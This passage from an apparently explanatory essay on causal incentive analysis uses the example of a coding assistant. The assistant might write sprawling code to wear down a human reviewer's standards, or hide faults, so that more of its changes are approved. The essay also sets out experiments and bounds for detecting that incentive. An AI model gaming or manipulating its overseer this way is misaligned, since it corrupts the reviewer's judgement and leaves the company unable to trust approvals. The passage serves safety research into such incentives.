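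By a standard calculation, the company would need about 600 reviewers in each group, each judging one test change, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 80% to 86%. It would need more if the assistant and reviewer will work together for longer, because a smaller effect would then make a sprawling week worthwhile for the assistant. If the reviewer will judge 100 later changes, a rise of just over one percentage point is enough, and detecting a one-point rise would take about 25,000 reviewers in each group. The number needed grows roughly with the square of the number of later changes, so failing to find an effect is least reassuring when there are many later changes, which is also when the effect matters most.

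To find out whether the reviewer needs a decision node, the company could test whether he reviews more carefully when faults are worse for him, then repeat the test after telling him that a panel will override all his verdicts. If he responds to the change in stakes only when his verdicts count, he is adapting because of their consequences, which is how Kenton and colleagues identify a decision.

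The guarantee that the method finds the right agents depends on strong assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally after every intervention, and experimenters must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like, which nobody can do to a reviewer. The method can also merge agents that share a utility. In an assistance game, it assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. A reviewer and an assistant that both cared only about good code might therefore look like one agent, with no separate overseer to analyse.

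*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can find an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them. It proposes a continuous measure instead, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal. A continuous measure may suit a reviewer who adapts to some consequences and ignores others.

Experiments on the assistant are also necessary, because it may not have learned the objective in the diagram. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so the goal of getting the coin could not fully explain its behaviour. The coding company could tell its assistant that a new reviewer will judge all later changes. If the assistant then stops writing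 sprawling code, it was probably doing so partly to wear down the old reviewer. If it continues, that may simply be how it writes code.

### When a fixed overseer is close enough

No diagram can include everything about a person. Engineers who trace a system failure to its source have a similar problem, because they rarely know the true causal graph. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) proves that an analysis based on the wrong graph can find the true sources only if that graph can reproduce the system's behaviour both in normal operation and during the failure. It then compares the results from sparser and denser graphs. An analyst of incentives can make the same comparison, but accurate predictions aren't enough, because a diagram that merges the reviewer's standards into his approvals could predict every approval and still miss the incentive.

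Sometimes a bound can replace a detailed model of the reviewer. The assistant loses one approval in a sprawling week, a figure the company can estimate from its records. The reviewer can't approve more than every later change, however worn down he is, so the assistant can gain at most 0.2$N$ approvals through his standards, where $N$ is the number of later changes. With four later changes, the gain is at most 0.8, which is less than the one approval lost. The company can therefore treat his standards as fixed without knowing how they change. The bound doesn't cover his beliefs, and the incentive to hide faults is strongest when he has few later changes to judge.

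The approximation fails if the relationship lasts longer than the analyst assumed, and it can also fail if the relationship changes form. For example, if the company responded to a hidden fault by replacing the reviewer with a committee, later approvals would depend on different people. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change in this way, and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* suggests decision trees as a more flexible alternative.

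It is also reasonable to treat a reviewer's standards as fixed if the reviewer has no contact with the assistant. If the company trains the assistant only on approvals collected beforehand, nothing the assistant writes can affect them. This stops being true once the company adds new approvals from people who have read the assistant's code. Their standards may shift because they work every day in software it wrote, even if they have never reviewed any of its changes.

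The assistant's limited abilities are a weaker reason for treating the reviewer as fixed. An assistant may never discover that sprawling code wears the reviewer down, because the benefit comes weeks later and is easy to mistake for luck. The path criterion does not account for this because it describes what an optimal agent could gain. The 2019 paper accepts that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic but defends it as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. The company should therefore repeat the experiments with each new version of the assistant, even if the reviewer has not changed.
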